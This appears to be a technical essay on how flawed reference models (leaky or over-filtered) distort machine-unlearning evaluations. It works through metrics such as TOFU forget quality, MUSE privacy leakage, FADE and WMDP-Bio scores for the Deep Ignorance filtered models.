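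Hsu and colleagues counted the epochs (passes through the data) a model needed before its loss on the forgotten images came within 5% of the original model's. On CIFAR-10, the model retrained without those images needed 17.33 epochs on average, while NegGrad+ needed one. NegGrad+ had scored almost the same on the accuracy measures as RURK, which hadn't relearned the images after 30 epochs.

If the reference had been leaky and had needed only 4 epochs (a made-up number), NegGrad+ would still have failed. But a method that retrains only the last layers of the network needed 4.33 epochs, and another that weakens selected weights needed 7.33, so both would have passed, even though they fall far short of the actual reference.

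Fast relearning by the reference model doesn't prove that knowledge leaked into it. On a much smaller set of images, the retrained model needed only 3.33 epochs to relearn, even though Hsu and colleagues had trained it from scratch to keep out outside knowledge. The three unlearning methods with reported times needed between 2.00 and 4.67 epochs. When the reference time is this short, methods have little room to fall below it, so the test can hardly separate good methods from bad ones.

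### Forget quality

The main forgetting score in *TOFU* is two-sided, and it compares distributions instead of averages. For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five wrong answers in the same form. They then compute what they call the truth ratio:

$$t(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

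$P$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and the exponents correct for the answer's length in tokens. A low ratio indicates that the model assigns a higher length-corrected probability to the correct answer than to incorrect ones. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have raised the probability of the exact wording used in training.

Each model now has one ratio per question. Let $G_U(x)$ and $G_R(x)$ be the shares of questions on which the unlearned model and the retain model have a ratio of at most $x$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest difference between these two curves:

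$$D = \sup_x |G_U(x) - G_R(x)|$$

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value counts as good forgetting, and 0.05 is the usual threshold. For a forget set of $k$ questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

$$p \approx 2\exp(-kD^2)$$

This formula shows how strongly the score reacts to a faulty reference. If a method is perfect, its ratios have the same distribution as the ideal reference's, so the measured $D$ is the distance between the actual and ideal references. With the 400 questions in *TOFU*'s largest forget set, a distance of 0.05 gives a p-value of 0.74. A distance of 0.10 gives 0.04, which fails, and a distance of 0.15 gives 0.0002. For an imperfect method, the triangle inequality means the reference's error can't change $D$ by more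 than the distance between the two references. But the p-value depends exponentially on $D^2$, so even a small change in $D$ can decide the verdict.

The test becomes much more lenient with fewer questions. *TOFU*'s smallest forget set has 40 questions, and at that size a distance of 0.15 gives a forget quality of about 0.8. *TULIP* (2026) also applies the score to 20 questions about a sales contract, where even a distance of 0.40 would pass. A forget quality above 0.05 on a small set is therefore weak evidence that the unlearned model matches the reference, and even weaker evidence that it matches the ideal model.

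Maini and colleagues also tested a model with no knowledge of the authors, comparing Llama-2-7B before any training on *TOFU* with three retain models. The p-value was 0.0031 against the model trained without 20 of the authors, 0.0297 against the one trained without 10, and 0.165 against the one trained without 2. They conclude that the test doesn't separate the base model from the retain models, but by their own threshold of 0.05 it does in two of the three cases. If each comparison used the matching forget set, the formula implies distances of about 0.13, 0.15 and 0.25, so the only comparison that passed had the largest distance.

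A method that made the model completely ignorant of the forgotten authors again could fail, probably because of what the retain model learned from the other authors. That verdict is fair if the claim being tested is only that the dataset is gone, but not if the claim is that the model knows nothing about the forgotten authors.

Forget quality can mislead even when the reference is clean. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 1% of *TOFU* from Llama-3.1-8B. The logarithm of the p-value improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet in the examples they print, the model still recited the forgotten answers word for word. When they scored the original answers instead of the paraphrases, the value fell to −31.05, because gradient ascent had lowered the probability of the paraphrases much more than that of the original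 answers it was supposed to remove.

### Privacy leakage

MUSE's privacy score asks whether an outsider could tell that the forget set had been in the training data. Lee and colleagues use a membership test called Min-K% Prob, which relies on a model's loss being lower on text it has trained on. They run the test on the forget set and on similar text that the model never saw, then compute the AUC, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. In their convention, an AUC near 0 means that the forget set still looks like training data. At 0.5 the test does no better than chance, and well above 0.5 the loss on the forget set is suspiciously high. The score compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's:

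$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{A_U - A_R}{A_R} \times 100$$

A method passes if its score is between −5 and 5. Because the score is two-sided, a reference that retains knowledge of the text can cause a worse method to rank first. As an invented example, suppose the ideal reference would have an AUC of 0.50, but the actual one has 0.40 because it retains knowledge of part of the text. A method with an AUC of 0.40 then gets a perfect 0, although its score against the ideal reference would be −20. A method with an AUC of 0.50 matches the ideal reference exactly but gets +25, which counts as excessive forgetting.

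Lee and colleagues explain that comparing every model with 0.5 instead of a reference can fail because the forget set and the unseen text may differ for reasons unrelated to training, which moves even a clean model away from 0.5. Using the retrained model as the reference corrects for such differences. But if the retrained model has an AUC of 0.40, the cause could be that the texts differ or that the model is leaky, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

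The tolerance is also narrow. The retrained model's AUC on the news articles was 0.47, so a method passes only if its AUC is between about 0.447 and 0.494. A model with an AUC of 0.5, meaning the membership test does no better than chance, would score about +6 and fail.

*GROM* (2026) still uses this score, and reports −3.80 on the news articles for its own method and values above 100 for two older ones. If its retrained model also had an AUC near 0.47, then −3.80 is a difference of less than 0.02 in AUC, and a reference error of that size could account for all of it. No plausible error in the reference could account for the values above 100. *EvoMU* (2026) notes that the membership test can vary a lot with the sample of text, so small differences may be noise anyway.

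### Recognition of slightly altered images

Hsu and colleagues use the term "residual knowledge" in a narrower sense, for what an image classifier can still recognise in the immediate neighbourhood of a forgotten picture. They alter a forgotten image $x$ with label $y$ by amounts too small to see and compare how often the unlearned model $u$ and the retrained model $r$ still give the right label:

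$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[u(x') = y]}{\Pr[r(x') = y]}$$

Here $x'$ is a randomly altered version of the image, and $\tau$ limits the size of the alteration. Both probabilities are estimated by sampling, and their ratio is averaged over the forget set. On CIFAR-10, with alterations of size about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images had residual knowledge in this sense.

The ideal ratio is 1. Hsu and colleagues regard a ratio above 1 as the main privacy risk and a ratio below 1 as more tolerable, so the score is mostly one-sided. A leaky reference recognises more of the altered images, which raises the denominator and can hide a problem. For instance, if the unlearned model is right 60% of the time and the ideal reference would be right 50% of the time, the ratio should be 1.2. If the actual reference is right 65% of the time, the ratio is 0.92 and no longer indicates the main privacy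 risk.

For a single image, the reference's error multiplies every method's ratio by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Averaging over many images can change the ranking, because the reference may be leaky on some images and not others. For example, an ideal reference might be right half the time on each of two images. If method A is right 60% of the time on the first and 40% on the second, its average ratio is 1.0. If method B is right 40% and 70% of the time, its average is 1.1. But if the actual reference is right 50% of the time on the first image and 90% on the second, the averages become 0.82 for A and 0.79 for B, and B wrongly appears to have retained less.

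RURK doesn't use a reference during training, so a leaky one can't distort the training. It searches for altered images that the model still recognises and trains the model to get them wrong, which lowers the numerator whatever the denominator is. But without a reference, the method has no target level of forgetting at which to stop, which may be why a model trained with RURK misclassifies more of the forgotten images than the retrained model does.

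### Why a method can end up further from the reference than it started

Cho and colleagues think that scores based on fixed answers miss too much, and propose to compare everything the two models might say. Their measure, FADE, samples answers from each model and checks how probable the other model finds them. For a prompt $c$,

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_R}\left[\log \frac{p_R(x \mid c)}{p_U(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_U}\left[\log \frac{p_U(x \mid c)}{p_R(x \mid c)}\right]$$

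where $p_R$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities that the reference and the unlearned model give to an answer. The result is 0 if the models behave identically and has no upper limit. For language models, they draw 100 answers per question from each model. They also compute FADE between reference models trained with different random seeds, to find the lowest value a method could realistically reach.

None of the five methods tested on *TOFU* came near that level. Two methods based on preference training levelled off far above it. Gradient ascent, with or without training on the retain set, moved the model further from the reference as unlearning went on.

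When asked about the profession of a forgotten author's father, the reference models guessed ordinary jobs such as dermatologist, videographer or accountant. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives", and one of the preference-trained models often said that the subject was beyond its understanding. A model that had never read about the author would not give either response.

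A leaky reference, which retains part of the target knowledge, would make unlearning look harmful more often. It is closer to the original model, which has all of that knowledge, than the ideal reference would be. It is also further from an unlearned model that never states the target fact.

A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a model either states the forgotten fact or says something else, and that the models differ only in how often they state it. If two models do so with probabilities $p$ and $q$, FADE reduces to

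$$(p-q)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

Let the original model state the fact 90% of the time and the unlearned model once in ten million times. A clean reference guesses it 2% of the time, and a leaky one states it 20% of the time. With these invented numbers, the distances are:

| Model | FADE from the clean reference | FADE from the leaky reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.36 | 2.51 |
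| Unlearned | 0.24 | 2.95 |

Against the clean reference, unlearning brought the model much closer. Against the leaky one, it appears to have pushed the model further away.

Leakage probably doesn't explain what Cho and colleagues found on *TOFU*. The reference models never saw the deleted answers, and a model that repeats one word is far from any sensible reference. But the same finding would need more careful interpretation if the reference were pretrained on filtered web text, because a method could look harmful simply because it removed knowledge that the reference had kept.

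Their image experiments have the opposite fault. They had image generators unlearn the style of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh, one at a time, but trained the reference without all three. The reference is therefore over-filtered for any single request, because its training also left out two styles that it should have included. It's hard to predict which way this moves the scores, because how a model paints an unfamiliar style may depend on the other painters in its training data. Every method moved the model further from the reference on every style, by at least 41, while references trained with different seeds were less than 2 apart. For Monet, the original model was 84.4 from the reference, and after unlearning the four methods ended between 171.6 and 334.7.

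The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of reference. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* examined 170 unlearned models that still worked properly. Of these, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model in accuracy on the forgotten and retained questions, but 159 had moved further from it in their internal activations. When the aim is only to remove hazardous knowledge, a model can be far from the reference without having failed, since a model that refuses or produces nonsense is also far from it. The evaluator then needs to know in which direction the model moved, which a two-sided measure such as FADE doesn't record.

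## What do language models filtered to different strengths show?

The examples so far mostly used invented reference scores. Real scores are available for hazardous knowledge because O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models that differ mainly in how strictly the training data was filtered. The same unlearned model can appear to have forgotten 55% or 80% of the target knowledge, depending on which filtered model is the reference, even though the filters cover the same subject and overlap heavily.

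### The training data and the filters

Each model first trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text, drawn from about 410 million documents. A final stage added 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and the rest mostly from scientific papers, Wikipedia and worked examples of instructions. O'Brien and colleagues included extra science in this stage so that the unfiltered model would do reasonably well on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Its questions cover harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, so the benchmark measures only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They trained the unfiltered model just long enough to pass 50% on the public version and used the rest of their compute for filtered models.

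Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted specialised terms for the blocklist from 15,231 scientific papers on the target subject. It then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. After this check and the removal of terms that were too common in general biology papers, 6,178 terms remained. The blocklist catches any document that contains at least two of them.

The strong filter deletes every document the blocklist catches. The gentler filter sends those documents to a classifier, a smaller language model fine-tuned to recognise the target subject, and deletes only the ones it flags. The classifier flags a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a low score can lead to deletion.

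The weak filter in O'Brien and colleagues' main results combines the two procedures. It uses the blocklist alone on the web text, as the strong filter does, and adds the classifier only in the final stage. In that stage it deletes 4.96% of the documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter, and replaces them with documents that the blocklist flagged but the classifier cleared. The two main reference models therefore differ only in the last eleventh of their training.

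### What the 98% recall figure measures

A filter's recall is the share of target documents it catches, and its precision is the share of caught documents that are about the target. The blocklist had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28% on a test set made mostly of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. Its recall was 98.21% and its precision was 44.02% on a second test set, which adds documents from the web. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filter probably removes the vast majority of target documents.

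The recall figure may not hold for web text, because the expert-labelled examples are almost all scientific papers and the blocklist's vocabulary comes from papers in the same collection. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles. But a lecture based on a virology paper probably keeps much of the paper's vocabulary, so it's an easier test than a forum post by someone who never uses the technical terms.

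The second test set adds 1,027 target documents from the web, but the researchers took them from documents that the blocklist had already caught, so the blocklist's recall on them is 100% by construction. The published figures are consistent with this. Recall on the first test set's 9,782 target documents is 98.02%, which means the blocklist missed about 194. If it missed none of the added documents, recall on the second set would be 98.21%, which is the published figure. Neither test therefore measures how many web pages about the target subject get past the blocklist.

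Even a 2% miss rate could leave about 80,000 documents about the target in the web text. Llama 3.3 70B judged about 11% of a sample of 75,000 web documents that the blocklist caught to be about the target. If that sample is typical, the blocklist removed roughly 3.9 million target documents, which would be 98% of the total at that miss rate. This is a rough extrapolation, and the real number left behind could be much higher.

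The same sample suggests that nearly nine out of ten web documents the strong filter deleted were not about the target. The reference model trained on the filtered data is therefore likely to be both leaky and over-filtered.

### The scores

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with two question formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt contains the question and four possible answers, and the model picks one. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, corrects for their length, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Random guessing gives 25% in both formats.

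The researchers also removed some questions. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the full benchmark, so a model can score well without knowing any biology. To find the easiest questions to guess, the researchers gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. All three picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions, so the researchers dropped these and called the remaining 868 the robust set. For the cloze format, they dropped 197 questions that make no sense without all the options visible, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer, which left 1,076.

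They trained filtered models with all four combinations of the two procedures. General knowledge in this table is an average over four benchmarks on other subjects and everyday reasoning:

| Filter on web text | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice (robust set) | Cloze | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
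| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

All four filtered models score well below the unfiltered one in both formats, so filtering clearly worked to a large extent. But the estimate of how much target knowledge is left depends on the format. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance and the filtered models score 9 to 12. If everything above chance were knowledge, the filtered models would have kept between half and two-thirds of what the unfiltered model knows. By the same calculation, they would have kept at most 16% on cloze questions, where even the highest of their four scores is close enough to chance (25%) that it could be luck.

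### Knowledge or test-taking?

The filtered models score too far above 25% on the multiple-choice questions to be guessing at random. Either they know some of the answers, which would make them imperfect references, or they are good at working out the answer from the options, which an ideal reference could probably do too.

O'Brien and colleagues report separate scores for the shortcut questions, meaning the 405 that other models could answer from the options alone:

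| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Both filtered models do much better on the shortcut questions than on the robust ones, as expected if they exploit cues in the options. But filtering also lowered the shortcut scores by 24 and 17 points, compared with about 9 points on the robust questions. Since filtering removed biology documents, this suggests that using the shortcuts takes some biology knowledge.

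One of the printed shortcut questions asks about the role of an enzyme in influenza viruses. Only one of its four options is a true statement about how those viruses reproduce, so a model that knows basic virology can pick it without seeing the question. This suggests that some of what looks like test-taking skill is knowledge of biology, which makes it hard to separate the two by sorting questions.

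The robust set also contains shortcuts, because it still includes questions that one or two of the three models answered correctly from the options alone. In the published figures, the three models got 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% of all 1,273 questions right without seeing the questions. Excluding the 405 that all three got right leaves scores of about 34%, 29% and 27% on the robust set. One of the three models therefore scored about as high as the filtered models, which did see the questions.

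The comparison is inexact. The three models are larger and more capable than the filtered ones, so they're probably better at exploiting cues. But the researchers chose the robust set by removing questions that these same models had got right, which lowers their scores. A similar model not used in the selection would probably score higher.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models did badly only because they weren't used to the multiple-choice format. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, using the blocklist to exclude hazardous material. The unfiltered model's robust score rose from 43.55% to 45.62%, and the weak-filter model's from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap stayed at just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

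They take this as evidence that the filtered model really lacks the knowledge. That reasonably explains the gap, but the check doesn't show what accounts for the remaining 9 points above chance. The practice raised both models' scores by about 2 points without deliberately teaching either one any target knowledge, so at least a small part of a multiple-choice score can come from skill with the format.

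O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on the target subject to contain false information. They hoped that training on these papers would lower the filtered models' scores further, but the scores often rose. False statements shouldn't teach a model the right answers, and the researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit cues in the questions. When they perturbed the models' internal activations to draw out correct answers, multiple-choice scores also rose but cloze scores didn't, and the researchers again suspect that the models got better at test-taking.

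These results suggest that a good part of the multiple-choice excess comes from test-taking, but they don't rule out leakage. The cloze scores don't rule it out either, because that format may miss knowledge. A model might have learned a fact but still assign a higher probability to a wrong answer because that answer's wording is more common. Even the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance on cloze questions, so a small amount of leftover knowledge might not show up.

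### One unlearned model, four verdicts

Suppose an unlearning method lowers the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score from 42.97% to 38%. Suppose also that another method lowers the cloze score from 36.34% to 30%. Both unlearned models are hypothetical, but the reference scores are the published ones. The table shows the fraction forgotten, which is each drop as a share of the reference's drop:

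| Reference: filter on web text / final stage | Forgotten, 38% on multiple choice | Forgotten, 30% on cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist / blocklist | 65% | 53% |
| Blocklist / both | 55% | 66% |
| Both / both | 64% | 60% |
| Both / blocklist | 80% | 57% |

On multiple choice, the method achieves a little over half of the target forgetting when measured against one reference and four-fifths when measured against another. The reference scores differ by less than 3 points, but the unfiltered model scores only 6 to 9 points above them, so small differences between references greatly change the measured forgetting. That gap is small partly because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the models were only modestly capable.

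The weakly filtered reference model sets the strictest standard on multiple-choice questions but the most lenient on cloze questions. An evaluator can't fix the problem by always choosing the reference with the least target knowledge, because which reference appears to have the least depends on the question format.

They disagree about the strong and weak filters in particular. On multiple choice, the strong-filter model scores higher, 35.37% against 33.99%, although more of the target was missing from its training data. On cloze questions it scores lower, 24.44% against 26.77%. There may be a real reason for this, but sampling error is enough to explain it. With 868 questions and an accuracy near 35%, the standard error of a score is

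$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{868}} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 percentage points. The 1.38-point difference between the strong and weak filters on multiple choice comes to 12 questions, and the whole range across the four filtered models comes to 24. Because the models answered the same questions, some of the error cancels when comparing them, but the published averages don't reveal how much.

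An error of this size matters for the fraction forgotten. If the weak-filter model's score were one standard error lower, the method at 38% would have forgotten 47% of the target instead of 55%. If it were one standard error higher, the figure would be 67%. The paper also reports two different scores for the strong-filter model on the robust questions, 35.37% in one table and 34.68% in another, and this difference is enough to change the fraction from 65% to 60%.

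Retraining would add more variation, of the kind Yang and Yeung measured. The suite has only one model for each combination of filters, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between two models comes from the filters and how much from chance in training.

An evaluator with only one of these references would have no reason to doubt the result. With the reference that scores 36.75%, the unlearned model at 38% is just over 1 point away, and the evaluator might reasonably report that it matches a model trained on filtered data. With the reference that scores 33.99%, the same unlearned model is 4 points away, and the evaluator would probably report that knowledge remains.

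### Circuit breaking and the filtered models

The paper also tests circuit breaking, a method for suppressing knowledge after training. It trains small additional sets of weights so that hazardous text produces very different activations inside the model than before, while harmless text produces nearly the same ones. This is meant to disrupt the model's processing of the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, and a variant that adds adversarial training, to the unfiltered model and compared both with the filtered models.

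On multiple choice, the circuit-broken models score below the filtered ones. An evaluator who ran only this test, with a filtered model as the reference, would conclude from any one-sided score that circuit breaking had removed all of the target knowledge, and from a two-sided score that it had removed too much. The fraction forgotten would be above 100%.

On cloze questions, however, the circuit-broken models score slightly above the filtered ones, so the same evaluator would conclude that a little knowledge remained.

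Both conclusions look wrong after further training on ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the target. The circuit-broken models' scores on WMDP-Bio rose quickly and the safeguard stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The circuit-broken models are very unlikely to have learned the answers from the Wikipedia articles. If fine-tuning had only made the models better at taking tests, the filtered models' scores should have risen too. The most likely explanation is that circuit breaking left most of the knowledge in the models but made it temporarily hard to use.

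A cleaner reference wouldn't have prevented this error, because a method can push the multiple-choice score down to 25% without removing anything.

Some signs of suppression can be detected without further training. A model that has never learned a fact should still be able to repeat it from a passage it is given. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, supplying the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, but the same models with circuit breaking added tended not to give the right answer, even though it was in the abstract. A lack of knowledge wouldn't explain this failure, so a reference model that merely lacks the knowledge provides a useful contrast.

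Another sign is a score that is too low. *Compared to What?* (2026) compared models that had unlearned facts about people, such as the city associated with each person, to a model that had never learned them. A model that never learned the true city should not tend to rank it below other cities. With GPT-2, that model gave the correct answers an average log probability of −9.0 nats, while two models treated with NPO, a common unlearning method, gave them −33 and −36. Part of this drop was general damage, because NPO also made correct answers less probable for people none of the models had learned about. But on GPT-2, the log probabilities of the unlearned facts fell by a further 8 to 10 nats.

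So when an unlearned model scores below the reference, the method may have taught it to avoid the right answers. For circuit breaking, the multiple-choice gap alone isn't strong evidence of avoidance, since the filtered models' scores may include both leakage and test-taking. But together with the recovery on Wikipedia text, the gap should make an evaluator suspicious.

The filtered models also withstood further training better than the circuit-broken ones when O'Brien and colleagues trained both on text about the target itself. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards had. Viewed as a relearning test, this result suggests that filtering leaves much less knowledge in place than circuit breaking does, which is consistent with the Wikipedia result.

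Slow relearning doesn't prove that a reference model has no residual knowledge, because relearning speed also depends on other factors. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the unfiltered and strong-filter models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the difference in relearning speed can disappear or reverse without any change in what the models know.

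### Filtered references in later work

The choice of filtered reference can matter even more in a relearning test than in the multiple-choice example. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared three ways of keeping medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One deletes whole documents, another keeps the flagged words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, and the third removes the flagged words. The paper then measured how much further training each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. It did the same for models unlearned with RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on the target subject.

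At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to relearn as the RMU model. The model trained without predicting the flagged words needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with those words removed needed 13 times as many. RMU's relearning time is therefore two thirds of the reference's if the reference is the document-filtered model, but less than a tenth if it is the word-removal model.

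These three filtered models presumably kept different amounts of target knowledge, because a document filter misses relevant passages in documents that look harmless overall. But the caution about relearning speed applies here too, and the ratios don't measure leakage directly.

A model can also be harder to retrain on a subject than a filtered model is. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also trained the model to get worse at medical text during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as many tokens as a model made by filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. It would easily pass the relearning test if the filtered model were the reference. But it could pass because the added training made the subject harder to learn, rather than because it knew less than the filtered model.

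The Deep Ignorance models are available for this kind of comparison. The model card *deep ignorance unfiltered* covers 18 models, many with checkpoints saved during training. One model was trained on data from what O'Brien and colleagues call the extra-weak filter. This filter uses the same blocklist and classifier, but deletes a document only if the classifier scores it above 0.5. It removed 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of those in the final stage, so it probably left much more of the target in the training data than the other filters.

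The extra-weak filtered model would be useful for checking how much a reference model's leftover knowledge biases an unlearning evaluation, because it should know more than the other filtered models but less than the unfiltered one. The four filtered models with published scores are too close together for this check. O'Brien and colleagues released the extra-weak model but list its results as "Not Included", and no published study from 2026 appears to have used it as a reference for unlearning.

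## What happens when the filter removes too much?

There is good reason to filter aggressively when building a reference model without the target knowledge, because the model may learn something from even a few missed documents. But aggressive filtering also removes harmless knowledge, so comparisons with the reference model can make a precise unlearning method look incomplete and hide damage to neighbouring subjects.

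### How harmless knowledge gets lost

Filters most often remove too much because developers deliberately set them to. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* flipped some of a classifier's labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. For a poor classifier, it suggests lowering the threshold until the filter catches nearly all of the target, and accepting the false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar choice, so they used a blocklist with a precision of only 44% on one of their test sets.

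A perfect classifier wouldn't solve the problem, because harmful and harmless subjects share knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give the example of vaccine manufacture, which overlaps with what someone would need to know to develop a biological weapon. One of their experiments shows how large an overlap can be even when every label is right. They trained a small model on children's stories from 45 of 48 topics and tested it on the other three. It predicted stories about deadlines, one of the excluded topics, as well as a model trained on all 48 topics had after 65% of its training. Presumably most of what it needed (grammar, vocabulary, the way such stories go) was in the stories it trained on.

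Roland and colleagues define the ideal score on a forgotten topic as 0%. To get a filtered model close to that score, they would have had to remove most of the other stories too. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which summarises the work, leaves open whether any method can cleanly separate some dangerous capabilities from general knowledge.

Filters also lose harmless text because they usually keep or delete whole documents. One sample document in the token-filtering paper is about hydroponic farming and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. If that sentence belongs to the target, a document filter has to delete the text about farming as well. Leaving such sentences in can teach the model some of what the filter was meant to remove. According to the paper, GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short French phrases scattered through English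 web pages.

A filter can remove a style of writing along with the knowledge it targets. Roland and colleagues took their virology text from a repository of scientific papers. A model trained without any papers would do badly on that text partly because the style was unfamiliar, so they included general scientific papers, processed in the same way, in every model's training data. Without this precaution, the evaluation would understate the reference model's knowledge of virology.

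### How a precise method comes to look deficient

Suppose the target is how to make a virus more dangerous, and each test question offers four answers, two of which contradict basic cell biology. A model that has lost only the target can rule out those two and guess between the others, so it gets about 50% right. If the filter also removed cell biology, the reference model has to guess among all four and gets 25%.

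An unlearning method that worked perfectly would score 50% on this test, 25 points above the reference model, and the evaluator would conclude that dangerous knowledge remained. If the original model got every question right, the calculated fraction forgotten would be 50/75, or 67%. Further unlearning could close the gap only by destroying the model's knowledge of cell biology, so a two-sided score would reward excessive forgetting.

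The same reference also distorts tests of harmless knowledge. Yoon and colleagues want researchers to measure general usefulness against the reference, which is sensible if filtering removed only what it was meant to. If it also removed cell biology, an unlearning method that destroys a model's knowledge of the subject will match the reference. A two-sided score will then penalize a method that preserves this knowledge, because it does better than the reference.

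### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used two filters of different breadth to remove biology from training data, and measured how much each filter reduced the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The models had 254 million parameters and were trained on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens.

Wikipedia runs a service that scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers assigned every article to its highest-scoring topic. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Their weak filter removes only the biology articles. Their strict filter also removes medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain biology. Because each article gets only one label, an article on malaria could easily end up under medicine, and the weak filter would then leave its account of the parasite's life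 cycle in the training data.

The researchers compared both filters with their own method, selective gradient masking. It reserves one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Articles labelled as biology can change only this reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. The remaining articles train the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of biology.

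They then measured each model's loss on held-out articles. Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because going from 3 to 2 takes far more training than going from 10 to 9. So they trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve for each group of subjects,

$$\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $C$ the training compute. With this curve, they could convert a model's loss into the compute $C'$ at which an unfiltered model would have reached it. The penalty is the shortfall from the full training budget $C_0$, or $1 - C'/C_0$. A penalty of 67% means that the model predicts those articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a third of the compute.

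| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The two filtered models are almost the same on biology, so an evaluator who looked only at the target would have little reason to prefer either as a reference. However, the strict filter gains one point on biology and loses 60 points on the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment.

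The extra point may not come from removing biology. The strict filter removed biology passages from medical articles, but it also removed chemistry that would have helped the model predict harmless sentences in a biology article. Either removal raises the loss on the biology test.

Gradient masking falls almost halfway between the two filters on the neighbouring subjects, so it appears to have spared 29 points' worth of harmless knowledge if the strict filter is the reference, but destroyed 31 points' worth if the weak filter is. Shilov and colleagues favour the first interpretation. They argue that the method kept some medicine and chemistry while learning less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did. The biology figures support the second of these claims. Whether losing 38% on the neighbouring subjects is acceptable depends on how much the ideal reference would have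 lost.

The ideal penalty is probably above 7%. Medicine draws on biology, so a model without any biology should be somewhat worse at predicting medical articles, and the researchers expect that a perfect filter would have produced a larger penalty here than the weak one did. The ideal is also very likely below 67%, because the strict filter removed every article that the classifier had labeled as being about mineral deposits or health insurance. Gradient masking falls in the middle of this wide range. The researchers repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare as the target and found similar trends.

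### Why general scores don't reveal the problem

The negative penalties in the last column mean that both filtered models predict general articles better than the unfiltered model does. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, so the steps that would have gone to biology went to culture, geography and history.

This creates a further mismatch with any method that starts from the unfiltered model. A method that removed biology and left general knowledge unchanged would have a penalty of 0%, which is 10 points worse than the weak filter and 15 points worse than the strict one. An evaluator might well attribute that gap to damage from unlearning. Gradient masking has a penalty of 5% relative to the unfiltered model, but its penalty appears to be 15 to 20 points when measured against the filtered ones.

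The strict filter has the best general score of the three, but it is also the only one that ruined performance in medicine. So a general average that stays level, or even rises, is weak evidence that filtering a reference did no collateral harm.

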